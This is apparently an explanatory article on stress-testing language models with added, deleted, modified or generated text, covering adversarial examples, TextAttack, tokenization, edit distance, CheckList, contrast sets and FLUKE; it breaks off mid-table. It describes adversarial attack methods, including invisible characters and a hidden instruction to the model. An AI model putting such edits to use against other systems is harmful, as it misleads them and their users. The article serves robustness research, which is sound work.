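# Adding, deleting, modifying and generating text to stress-test language models

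## Testing a language model with altered text

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers usually measure what a model can do by counting how many questions it gets right on a fixed test with known answers. In stress-testing, the tester adds, deletes or modifies text in the questions, or generates new questions aimed at a suspected weakness, and then checks whether the model still answers correctly. The idea came from image recognition, where researchers showed in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, name *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, by Jia and Liang (2017), as the first work to apply the idea to neural networks that process text.

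### Items, gold answers and accuracy

Each item in such a test consists of the text given to the model and the answer counted as correct, called the gold answer. Jia and Liang took their items from SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. One item pairs a paragraph about the American football player Peyton Manning with a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The gold answer is John Elway. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold answer. Free-text answers can match partially, so SQuAD testers use the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

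In *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford lecture slides on natural language processing, Potts describes the standard way to evaluate a system. Researchers create a dataset by a single process, divide it into a training part and a test part, and build the system on the training part. They score it on the test part only after development has ended, and report the score as an estimate of how well the system generalizes. The weakness of this method is that both parts come from the same process, so any habits of the people who wrote the questions appear in both. A system that has learned those habits will score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

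*BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model can correctly pick the soda can without seeing the question, because it is the only drink on the list.

Cues like this are common. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose the correct option with the question hidden, then tested it on items it had not trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions on which guessing gives 25%, and 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset of an older benchmark whose makers had tried to remove such cues. The options alone therefore often reveal the answer, though as Chandak and colleagues point out,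 this does not show that an ordinary model takes the shortcut when it can see the question.

Removing the items that one model can guess may leave many that another can still answer without the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 exam questions for Ukrainian judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku's score with the question hidden fell to 20.4%, below chance, but GPT-5.6, a stronger model, still got 51.5% right. Some of this may be knowledge, since a model that knows the law can recognise the one option that reads like real law. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) similarly argues that a model can reach the right option by legitimate means, such as inferring the missing question. In the soda can item, for example, the other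 three options hint at a question about recycling. A high average could therefore reflect real ability, shallow cues or some mixture of the two.

### The adversary as a function

To get more information out of the same test set, Jia and Liang introduce an adversary. The word suggests a person, but they mean a procedure: a function *A* that takes an item, and optionally the model under test, and returns a new item. An item in their notation is a triple (*p*, *q*, *a*) of paragraph, question and gold answer, and the adversary's output is another triple (*p*′, *q*′, *a*′). With *f* for the model and *D* for the test set, standard accuracy and adversarial accuracy are

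$$\mathrm{Acc}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big((p,q,a),f\big) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Adv}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),f\big)$$

Here |*D*| is the number of items and *v* is the model's score on a single item, which is the F1 score for SQuAD and 1 for right or 0 for wrong elsewhere. The formulas differ only in that the one on the right passes each item through *A* before the model sees it. The gap between the two numbers therefore depends on both the model and the adversary, and a different adversary can produce a very different gap. For the right-hand number to be meaningful, Jia and Liang require each new item to be valid, so that a human reader would accept its gold answer, and to stay in some sense close to the original.

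Their adversary added one sentence to the end of the Manning paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The sentence is irrelevant to the question of who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but a reading system called BiDAF changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen systems of the time, adding sentences of this kind lowered the average F1 score from 75% to 36%.

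TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for an open-source testing library, describes a run on 200 film reviews that an older kind of neural network had to label as positive or negative. The network labelled 157 correctly, so its standard accuracy was 78.5%. For each of those 157 reviews, the software then searched for a small spelling change that would make the network switch its label, and it found one for 128. The network's labels for the other 29 stayed correct, so its adversarial accuracy was 14.5% (29 out of 200). The 43 reviews it got wrong at the start count as wrong in both figures. The page also reports an "attack success rate" of 81.5%, which is 128 out of 157 rather than out of 200, so readers comparing published figures need to check which denominator each one uses.

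The 14.5% is a worst-case figure, and careless typing would do far less harm. The software needed about 33 tries per successful change, and it altered about 15% of the words on average, or roughly three words in a text of about nineteen.

Both examples start from an existing item, but testers can also write items from scratch. Potts shows a well-known type, the Winograd sentence: "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." The reader has to work out what "it" refers to, and changing "small" to "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy. A newly written item has no earlier triple to feed into *A*, so the tester computes standard accuracy on a new test set. The tester can't compare the result with an original that the model got right, but has more freedom in what to test. Potts notes that such a set need not be meant to make the system fail, and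 can test whether it handles negation or number words, for example.

### What the tester knows about the model

The letter *f* inside *A* is optional, and leaving it out or putting it in makes for two rather different kinds of test.

A tester who doesn't use *f* fixes the edits in advance and gives every model the same altered items. Jia and Liang built one such adversary, which picks at random from sentences that human checkers have approved and needs no access to any model.

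With *f*, the edits depend on how the tested model behaves. Zhang and colleagues distinguish black-box attacks, in which the tester can only send in text and see the output, from white-box attacks, in which the tester also knows something of the model's internals, such as its numerical parameters. Black-box attacks differ in how much of the model's output they need. Jia and Liang's main adversary tries a few approved sentences on the model and keeps the most damaging one, which requires only the model's answers. Another of their adversaries assembles ten-word strings by trial and error, which requires the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. *HotFlip* (2017) is a white-box method that chooses which characters to replace, insert or delete by computing derivatives, which estimate how much each possible change would increase the model's error.

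Edits made with more access to a model generally do more damage, but the damage may be specific to that model. The ten-word strings that Jia and Liang tuned against a version of BiDAF lowered its F1 score to 4.8%, while Match-LSTM scored 58.4% on the same items. A tester who wants to know how badly one model can fail has good reason to use that model in the search for edits. Items tuned against one model are a poor basis for ranking several, since they put that model at a disadvantage. Fixed edits avoid this problem but miss any worse edits that a search would have found.

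### Levels of text, and tokens

Researchers sort edits by the size of the unit they change. At the character level, a tester swaps, drops or inserts letters, as in a typo. At the word level, the tester replaces one word with another, perhaps a synonym. At the sentence level, the tester paraphrases a sentence or adds a new one. Because models now accept long inputs, testers also work at the document level, where they add, remove or reorder entire passages. According to *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021), character edits often succeed but tend to leave ungrammatical text, and developers can easily defend against them.

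A language model works with tokens rather than any of these units. Before the model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains that a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and that in English it averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Spelling, capitals and spaces all affect which tokens the software produces, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front may become three different tokens.

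An edit that a person barely notices can therefore give the model a noticeably different sequence of numbers. *perturber* (2026) describes a software library for making such edits and shows cases in which a doubled space or a typo changed a model's answer. In another case, replacing a word with one easily confused with it changed the answer but not the number of tokens, so a longer sequence cannot be the whole explanation. These are a few chosen cases, so they don't show how often such edits change a model's answer.

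Tokens also help to explain why models have had trouble with questions about letters, such as how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) gave models a log of keystrokes, including backspaces, and asked for the resulting text. GPT-4 got none of these right and GPT-5 got all of them. Reasoning models such as GPT-5, which write out intermediate steps before answering, avoid the problem by spelling words out letter by letter. This takes many more tokens. On the keystroke tasks, GPT-5 used about 1,000 and GPT-4 used 22.

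Tokenization does not explain every letter-level error. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models, all now old, including GPT-4o. They found only a weak link between how a word splits into tokens and success at counting its letters. The length of the word and the true count mattered more. The link was clearer for finding a letter's position, where accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer.

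### Why text is not like an image

In the standard demonstration from image research, a network correctly labels a photograph of a pig. The researcher then adds a pattern of noise too faint for the eye to detect, and the network labels the result an airliner. Because pixel values are continuous, the researcher can always make a change too small to see. Such a change doesn't alter what the photograph shows, so the researcher can assume that "pig" is still the right answer.

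TextAttack observes that two strings are either identical or different, and a reader can in principle spot any difference. Since no change to the characters is truly invisible, some testers instead require the new text to look almost the same, with only a character or two changed, and others require it to mean the same. The nearest thing to an invisible change is to alter how the text is split into tokens. *Say Anything but This* (2026) notes that one visible string can correspond to several different token sequences. Ordinary users can't make this change, because the software splits text by a fixed rule. When researchers made it in *Broken Tokens?* (2025), models trained to follow instructions coped surprisingly well.

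A small edit to a text can change its meaning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of deleting a negation. Removing "not" from "the film was not good" turns a negative review into a positive one, whereas changing one pixel in a picture of a cat still leaves a picture of a cat. A tester who edits text therefore always has to check whether the gold answer is still correct, however small the edit.

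### Oversensitivity and overstability

Some small edits change the correct answer and others don't, so a model can fail in two opposite ways. It is oversensitive if it changes its answer when the edit should make no difference. It is overstable if it keeps its answer when the edit should change it, or if it treats a lookalike sentence as the real evidence. Jia and Liang use these terms to contrast text with images. The model that labeled a pig an airliner was oversensitive, while the system that answered Jeff Dean was overstable because it failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. Testing for only one fault is risky, because a model that ignored all small changes would look perfect on a suite of harmless typos.

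Typos are the clearest example of oversensitivity. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to the words of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including typos, extra spaces and split or merged words. Under the most harmful change on each benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 points of accuracy and GPT-5 lost 9.3. GPT-5 ran at its minimum reasoning setting and might well have lost less at a higher one. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

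Changing a single word in a programming exercise is enough to test for overstability. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and changed words such as "max" to "min", so that a correct program would have to do something different. They then ran the models' programs against the tests for the original problem. In 46% of cases the program still passed, which means the model had solved the original problem instead of the altered one. Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as having adapted, which is generous, because a program can fail the old tests without solving the new problem. The exercises also kept their original function names, which still pointed to the old task. When they replaced each name with a neutral word, the share of programs that passed the old tests dropped to 34%, so some of the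 apparent overstability was a response to contradictory prompts.

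## The four operations and the borders between them

The sentence about Jeff Dean was an example of adding text, the misspelt film reviews of modifying it, and the Winograd sentences of generating new items. The fourth operation is deleting text. The everyday meanings of these words are clear enough for most edits, but some common edits fit two of them at once, so it helps to define the operations exactly.

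### Definitions

The original text is a sequence *x* of *n* units, and the new text is a sequence *x*′ of *m* units. The tester must choose whether the units are characters, words or sentences. A sequence is a subsequence of a longer one if crossing out some of the longer one's units, while keeping the rest in order, leaves the shorter one. For example, "clinic opens weekdays" is a subsequence of "the clinic opens at 9 on weekdays", but "weekdays clinic opens" is not.

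- Adding produces an *x*′ that is longer than *x* and has *x* as a subsequence. The whole original survives in order, with something new before it, after it or in between.
- Deleting produces an *x*′ that is shorter than *x* and is a subsequence of it.
- Modifying produces an *x*′ whose parts the tester can line up with parts of *x*, although neither text is a subsequence of the other.
- Generating means writing *x*′ to a specification. It need not line up with any earlier text.

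Suppose an item consists of the passage "The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays" and the question "When does the clinic open on Tuesday?" The first three operations below change only the passage. For the last one, the tester writes a passage and a question to a specification. The passage must give an opening time for a range of days, and the question must ask about a day in that range that the passage does not name.

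| Operation | Passage | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays. | 9 |
| Add | The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays. The pharmacy opens at 8 on Tuesdays. | 9 |
| Delete | The clinic opens on weekdays. | Not stated |
| Modify | The clinic opens at 10 on weekdays. | 10 |
| Generate | The museum admits visitors from 11, Monday to Thursday. | 11 (new question: "When can visitors enter on Wednesday?") |

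A tester can edit the question in the same way. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Saturday" in the question is a modification, and the unchanged passage no longer contains an answer.

### Counting the edits

The usual measure of how far *x*′ is from *x* is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-unit insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Write *d*(*i*, *j*) for the distance between the first *i* units of *x* and the first *j* units of *x*′. Then

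$$d(i,j)=\min\begin{cases} d(i-1,j)+1\\ d(i,j-1)+1\\ d(i-1,j-1)+c\end{cases}$$

where *c* is 0 if the *i*-th unit of *x* is the same as the *j*-th unit of *x*′, and 1 if it is different. From top to bottom, the lines stand for deleting a unit, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. The calculation starts from *d*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *d*(0, *j*) = *j*, because emptying a text takes one deletion per unit and building one from nothing takes one insertion per unit. It ends at *d*(*n*, *m*).

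*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) uses this edit distance to limit the changes made by DeepWordBug, a program that misspells words to mislead a text classifier. DeepWordBug can change "Team" to "Texm" by substitution, "Tem" by deletion, "Tezam" by insertion or "Taem" by swapping two neighbouring letters. The first three changes each count as 1. The swap counts as 2 because the formula doesn't include swaps, and the shortest alternative is to substitute both letters. Other versions of edit distance count a swap as one step, so a reported distance means little unless the tester also lists the steps allowed.

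The distance is at least the difference in length between the two texts, since an insertion or deletion changes the length by one and a substitution doesn't change it. It equals that difference only if every step is an insertion or every step is a deletion, in which case one text is a subsequence of the other. A quick way to recognise a modification is therefore to check whether the distance is larger than the difference in length. For example, changing "9" to "10" makes the clinic passage one character longer, but the distance is 2.

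The distance and the operation can both depend on the choice of unit. The next table gives both for several edits to the clinic passage, with spaces counted as characters.

| New passage | In characters | In words |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic opens at 10 on weekdays. | 2, modify | 1, modify |
| The clinic opens on weekdays. | 5, delete | 2, delete |
| The clinic never opens at 9 on weekdays. | 6, add | 1, add |
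| The clinnic opens at 9 on weekdays. | 1, add | 1, modify |
| The clinc opens at 9 on weekdays. | 1, delete | 1, modify |
| Theclinic opens at 9 on weekdays. | 1, delete | 2, modify |
| The clinic opens at 9 on week days. | 1, add | 2, modify |

### Where the borders blur

An extra "n" in "clinic" both adds a character and modifies a word. How the edit affects a model depends on which unit the model works with. Gao and colleagues used misspelt words to attack classifiers that looked up each word in a dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same "unknown" word. Such dictionaries held no more than 50,000 words, while there are about eight billion possible strings of seven letters, so a random misspelling almost always fell outside the dictionary. When Gao and colleagues compared their four edits on short news items, the choice made little difference, because for the classifier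 all four replaced a word with "unknown". Swaps did less damage than the others, but only because each one used up 2 of the 30 steps allowed per text.

The news items averaged about 41 words, and one wrong letter was enough to make a word unknown, so in thirty steps the program could hide most of a text from the classifier while a person could still read it. With substitutions, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 24.8%. Current language models work with tokens instead, so two misspellings of the same word can become quite different sequences.

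Substitution isn't a basic step, since deleting "9" and then inserting "10" gives the same passage as substituting one for the other. Deletion and insertion are enough to turn any text into any other, because a tester can delete all of *x* and insert *x*′. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*, keep replacement as a third step and point out that with all three an attacker can reach every possible sentence. They equate the number of steps with the Levenshtein distance, but this is true only of the shortest sequence of steps. A program that inserts a word and later removes it has taken two steps and left the text unchanged.

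Guo and colleagues also build insertion out of replacement. They first train the model under attack to ignore a special blank token. To insert a word, their program puts a blank into the text and replaces it with the word it estimates will raise the model's error most. *HotFlip*, the white-box method mentioned earlier, treats inserting a letter as a series of replacements, because every later letter shifts one place. Researchers can therefore choose which operations to treat as basic according to convenience.

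The choice still affects what a search can find, because replacement alone never changes the number of units. Guo and colleagues tested their method on film reviews with BERT, a 2018 language model. The method cut accuracy from 90.4% to 3.5% by editing 1.3% of the tokens. A word-level version of HotFlip, which relies mainly on replacement, edited 2.7% and cut accuracy to 8.2%. Insertion and deletion may not explain the whole gap, because Guo and colleagues wrote that version of HotFlip themselves, and their own method also chooses new words from those a language model rates as likely.

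Edit distance is a poor guide to changes in meaning. Putting "never" into the clinic passage reverses the statement by adding one word. The edit still counts as an addition by the definition above, since every original word remains in order. Conversely, "The clinic opens on weekdays at 9" means the same as the original but is four single-word edits away from it.

That last edit keeps all the original words but reorders them, so neither text is a subsequence of the other and the edit counts as a modification. Reordering can change the meaning, as in "the clinic opens before the pharmacy" and "the pharmacy opens before the clinic".

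A full paraphrase lies on the border between modifying and generating. "Patients can come in from nine o'clock, Monday to Friday" shares no word with the clinic passage. The distance between the two texts is 10 words, the largest possible for texts of seven and ten words, and an unrelated sentence could score the same. A tester can match the two texts only by meaning, pairing "Monday to Friday" with "weekdays" and "nine o'clock" with "9".

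The paraphrase is a modification because the tester started from the clinic passage. TextAttack makes the same distinction, using "adversarial perturbation" only for changes to an existing input and not for inputs designed from scratch. Whether a text was generated thus depends on how the tester produced it, whereas anyone can check for additions and deletions by comparing two texts. If a tester writes a new item that happens to differ from an old one by only a word, the new item is still generated.

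Some edits change a text's characters without visibly changing the text. The *perturber* library of small edits, introduced earlier, includes one that replaces a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, and another that inserts zero-width spaces between letters. By the definitions, the lookalike letter is a modification and the zero-width space is an addition. Both are exceptions to TextAttack's observation that a reader can in principle spot any difference between two strings.

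One edit in the same catalogue wraps a text in an invisible mark for right-to-left display. Formally this is a small addition, but many programs then show the whole text reversed. Another edit adds an instruction to the model, hidden in invisible characters. Because this changes the task, *perturber* lists it as outside the scope of ordinary robustness tests.

The text that a tester writes may also differ from the text that reaches the model. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes classifiers that accept a fixed number of words, pad shorter texts with blanks and cut off the end of longer ones. If a passage already fills the limit, a word added at the start pushes the last word out, so the tester's addition reaches the model as a modification.

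### What each operation leaves in place

Testers can build each of the four kinds of edit out of others. The distinction is still useful because each operation leaves a different part of the item unchanged, and so gives the tester different things to control.

Adding leaves the original evidence in place. Jia and Liang write their altered items as (*p* + *s*, *q*, *a*), where *s* is the added sentence. They considered paraphrasing, the closest equivalent in language to faint noise in an image, but most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and accurate paraphrases are hard to produce automatically. When they added a sentence instead, they only had to make sure that it did not contradict the answer. The pharmacy sentence does not, but "On Tuesdays the clinic opens at 10" would. The tester also has to account for length, since a model may do worse on a longer text whatever the extra words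 are.

Deletion adds no new words, so the tester mainly needs to check whether the remaining text still determines the answer. If the tester deletes "on weekdays" from the clinic passage, it reads "The clinic opens at 9", and most people would still answer 9. Deleting "at 9" instead removes the answer. A deletion can also create a claim that the original did not make, for example when a tester removes a "not". *perturber*'s edit for removing common short words guards against this by keeping negations, question words and words of logic.

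A modification can leave the surrounding text, and often the length, unchanged, so if the model's answer changes, the tester can trace the change to a particular word. But the tester has to control how the new word relates to the old one. Replacing "9" with "nine" preserves the gold answer, while replacing it with "10" changes the gold answer. Reordering and paraphrasing leave less of the original in place, so the tester can't identify the cause of a failure as precisely.

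When a tester generates text, only the specification stays fixed. The tester has to work out the gold answer from scratch, and a failure is hard to explain without an original to compare with. A model that gets the museum item wrong may have had trouble with the range of days, the word "admits" or something else. To find out, the tester would have to vary those features one at a time, which means modifying the new item.

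### How published schemes divide the edits

Researchers have classified edits in several ways for different purposes. The schemes closest to the definitions above classify them by the operation the tester performs. Gao and colleagues list swap, substitution, deletion and insertion of letters. For words, Zhang, Hong and colleagues list synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion, of which only insertion and deletion change the number of words.

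They keep reordering separate because they want to prove that a classifier's label will hold under limited edits, and their proofs treat a change in the position of words differently from a change in the words themselves. Their substitutions are also narrower than modification in general, since they only replace words with synonyms. "10" is not a synonym of "9", so the modified clinic passage falls outside their scheme. An added sentence does too, because they class it separately as a sentence-level attack.

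The first version of *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), likewise lists four common types of change: replacing, inserting, deleting and reordering. A later version adds merging two tokens into one. The survey leaves out paraphrase and programs trained to write adversarial text.

Roth and colleagues treat the type of change as one of four components of an attack, along with the goal, the search method and the constraints. In one of their examples, an attacker wants a translation program to put "22C" into its German version of "Save me it's over 100F", and succeeds by changing "100F" to "102F". This edit is acceptable if the constraint is that readers should not become suspicious, but not if the meaning must stay the same. Many published attacks differ in a single component, so Roth and colleagues think that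 sorting whole attacks into classes exaggerates the differences between them.

Other lists classify edits by both the size of the unit and the kind of change. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) has paraphrase, synonym substitution, character substitution, and a joint category for inserting or removing words. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) comes fairly close to covering adding, deleting and modifying. Its five edits are inserting special characters, deleting words, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms, rewriting a sentence, and removing an entire component of the prompt, such as the examples. But it only adds special characters, as in "Ass!istant", so its list doesn't cover the pharmacy sentence.

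In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) also name four types, but different ones: character editing, word substitution, paraphrasing and "universal" perturbations, which are phrases that cause errors when an attacker adds them to many different texts. They put Jia and Liang's added sentences under data that researchers build to defeat a model's shortcuts, because those sentences exploit word-matching. As a result, two kinds of added text fall into separate categories.

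Schemes for testing current language models tend to group changes by the part of the prompt they affect. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues use four groups: manipulating words, adding context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, padding the ends of the prompt with special characters, and paraphrasing. Adding context and padding both count as adding here. Manipulating words covers typos, split words, merged words and extra spaces, so it includes adding, deleting and modifying.

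*perturber* divides its 68 edits into 11 families by what they change, such as characters, layout or date conventions. The word-level family includes dropping apostrophes, stretching "so" into "sooo" and swapping in synonyms. Another family contains a single edit that returns the text unchanged, as a baseline. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) has seven families. Six of them preserve meaning and are grouped by whether they change the surface form, the surrounding context or the instructions. It also grades each edit on five levels of severity, measured after the edit rather than taken from the level the tester requested.

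*Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-guided Interventions* (2024) classifies changes to mathematics and programming problems according to the problem's logic. Structural changes vary the reasoning or probe its steps, while representational changes alter only how the problem or its solution is written. Lower levels of the scheme record what changes and, separately, how the tester changes it. In the clinic passage, writing "9 a.m." for "9" would be representational. Adding "and an hour later on Tuesdays" would be structural, because the reader has to do a sum. Both edits only add words, so the four operations would class them both as adding.

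None of these schemes consists of exactly adding, deleting, modifying and generating. The closest is Guo and colleagues' insertion, deletion and replacement, which lacks generation. The four operations group what testers commonly do and are not an established standard, so a tester who reports results under these names still has to specify the edit. Even a narrower name can be ambiguous. *perturber* points out that "typos" may mean different edits in different studies, and its own catalogue separately lists letter-level typos, errors modelled on how people mistype, and rewrites in which a language model imitates human typing mistakes.

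## What the correct answer should be after an edit

The same operation can change the correct answer or leave it the same. Adding a sentence about the pharmacy doesn't affect the clinic's opening time, but adding "except Tuesday, when it opens at 11" does. So the tester also has to state, for each edit, whether the gold answer stays the same, changes to another known answer, or can no longer be determined from the text.

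The table gives an example of each for the question "When does the clinic open on Tuesday?" All but one of the passages are edited versions of "The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays", for which the gold answer is 9. Gold answers are in brackets.

| Operation | Answer stays the same | Answer changes | No answer possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | The new clinic opens at 9 on weekdays. (9) | The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays except Tuesday, when it opens at 11. (11) | The clinic opens at 9 on some weekdays. |
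| Delete | The clinic opens at 9 weekdays. (9) | The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays. (9, after deleting the Tuesday exception, which made it 11) | The clinic opens on weekdays. |
| Modify | The clinic opens at nine on weekdays. (9) | The clinic opens at 10 on weekdays. (10) | The clinic opens at 9 on weekends. |
| Generate | No earlier answer to keep | The clinic shuts at 6 p.m. each weekday, ten hours after it opens. (8) | The clinic shuts at 6 p.m. each weekday. |

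The deletion that changes the answer needs a longer starting passage because the original states a single time. Deleting words can't add a new time, so the remaining text must already support the new answer.

Whether an edit should change the answer also depends on the question. Replacing "9" with "10" changes the answer to "When does the clinic open on Tuesday?" but not the answer to "On which days does the clinic open?"

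A generated item has no original, so the tester decides the correct answer directly, usually before writing the text. For the generated passage in the middle column, the tester decided that the clinic would open at 8 and that the reader would have to work this out from the closing time. Leaving out "ten hours after it opens" makes the question unanswerable.

The correct answer after an edit is sometimes debatable. In the programming study described earlier, Ismailov and Asanova also replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones. One exercise asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. When they changed "characters" to "graphemes", "phonemes" and so on, the models still wrote programs that split the string at its spaces. Ismailov and Asanova count this as a failure to adapt. But a run of non-space phonemes in a written string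 presumably still ends at a space, so the old program may well be correct.

Their deletion test has a similar problem. They describe the deleted words as mostly harmless noise, which a model should ignore or ask about, but then count it as a fault when the model still succeeds.

### CheckList's three types of test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a testing method called CheckList, which makes the tester choose an expectation for every test. They borrowed the idea from software engineers, who often test a program by its inputs and outputs without looking at the code. CheckList has three types of test:

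- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple items, with gold answers, that all check one behaviour.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the model's output unchanged.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the output in a stated way.

Testers often generate the items for a minimum functionality test from a template. To test whether a model understands negation in reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the template "I ___ ___ the ___." The first gap takes a negation such as "didn't", the second a positive verb such as "love", and the third a noun such as "food". Every combination is a negative review, so the tester sets the gold answer only once. Ten entries per gap would give 1,000 items.

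One invariance test changed place names in tweets sent to airlines, which shouldn't affect whether a tweet counts as positive or negative. A directional test added "You are lame." to the tweets and required that the model's score not become more positive by more than 0.1. The expected output can also be a specific answer. If two questions both ask for the population of England and the tester replaces "England" with "Turkey" in one, the model should stop classing them as duplicates.

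Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so the tester can run them on text that has no gold answers. But a model can pass either test while being wrong both times. For example, a model that answers 7 to both "opens at 9" and "opens at nine" passes the invariance test.

When Ribeiro and colleagues tested Google's commercial sentiment service in late 2019, it failed on 76.4% of the negated reviews, 20.8% of the tweets with a changed place name, and 34.6% of the tweets with an added negative phrase. These figures are now only of historical interest.

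CheckList has no separate test type for questions that become unanswerable after an edit. A tester could cover them with a directional test that has "no answer" as the expected output.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses an exact new gold answer for each edited item instead of a fairly loose rule such as "the score must not rise". Researchers who knew a dataset well, often the people who had made it, altered items from its test set by hand. The edits were small but typically changed the gold answer. An original item and its altered versions form a contrast set.

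The edits are small so that the altered item keeps any misleading cues from the original. A model that relies on those cues tends to repeat its old answer, which is now wrong. Gardner and colleagues also wrote the edits without consulting a model, to avoid aiming them at one model's quirks.

They call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets because they count an edit as adversarial only if it changes the model's output without changing the gold answer.

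One of the ten datasets Gardner and colleagues used was DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. They changed words such as "shortest" to "longest", swapped the dates of events and added reasoning steps. MTMSN, a leading system at the time, had an F1 score of 79.9 on the original test and 54.2 on the altered items. Its contrast consistency, their term for the percentage of contrast sets in which a system gets every item right, was only 39.0%.

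Adding a step makes a question harder, which could explain some of the drop, but MTMSN scored higher on questions with added steps (67.5) than on questions with reordered events (47.3). On four of the other datasets, the researchers tested themselves on items altered by colleagues, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

For most of the datasets, each edit took one to three minutes. Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could make the edits, because a program that reliably changes the correct answer must usually already be able to do the task.

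### FLUKE

By 2025, language models were good enough to write many such edits. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to alter existing test items, and people then decided what the correct answers should be.

FLUKE has 17 kinds of edit, which its makers chose to cover the different levels of language:

- **Spelling and layout:** typos, capital letters and punctuation.
- **Word structure:** replacing a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix, or with a compound.
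- **Sentence structure:** turning an active sentence into a passive one, swapping the roles of two people or things, and adding a word with "and" or "or".
- **Meaning:** negation, and replacing words with synonyms, broader or narrower terms, idioms or invented words.
- **Discourse:** changing linking words such as "because", and adding words that express an opinion.
- **Varieties of English:** casual style and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore.
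- **Possible biases:** old-fashioned words, names from regions that are probably rare in training data, and changes in length.

Otmakhova and colleagues gave GPT-4o an instruction for each kind of edit and discarded any result whose Levenshtein distance from the original was larger than expected. For four classification tasks, paid annotators checked the edits and then labelled the new texts without seeing the old labels. For two tasks with longer answers, the researchers did the labelling themselves and used only 13 kinds of edit. This left about 100 edited items for each kind of edit on each task.

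An edit can preserve the correct answer, change it, or make the question unsolvable, as three school mathematics problems show. A problem about runners kept its answer when it was rewritten in Singlish. In another problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the varsity team, and the question is how many students are not. GPT-4o changed "are on varsity" to "are not on varsity", which changed the answer from 17 to 7. In a problem about counting blue birds, it replaced one "blue" with "sprat", the name of a small fish. It is unclear whether "sprat birds" are blue, so the total could be 29 or 32. The researchers rejected this item and all other unsolvable ones, so FLUKE doesn't test whether a model can identify questions that have no answer.

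Even a narrowly defined type of edit can change the correct answer more often in one task than in another. Negation changed the gold answer for 53% of the film-review sentences but 41% of the dialogues. Swapping two grammatical roles changed it for 82% of the items about what a pronoun refers to, but only 33% of the dialogues.

Otmakhova and colleagues combine both kinds of case in a single "unrobustness" score:

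$$U=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-o_i|$$

*N* is the number of matched pairs. For pair *i*, *o* is 1 if the model gets the original right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and *m* is the same for the altered version. Each version has its own gold answer, so the formula works whether or not the edit changes the answer. *U* is the percentage of pairs where the model gets one version right and the other wrong. For finding names in a text, where an answer can be partly right, *o* and *m* are F1 scores. A pair that the model gets wrong in both versions adds nothing to *U*, so *U* needs to be read alongside accuracy.

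The study tested eight models. The researchers trained three small ones, BERT, GPT-2 and T5, for each classification task. The five large ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, received only instructions and also did the two tasks with longer answers. The table gives *U* for GPT-5, the newest of the eight.

| Task | Spelling | Negation | Average over all edits |
|---|---|---|---|
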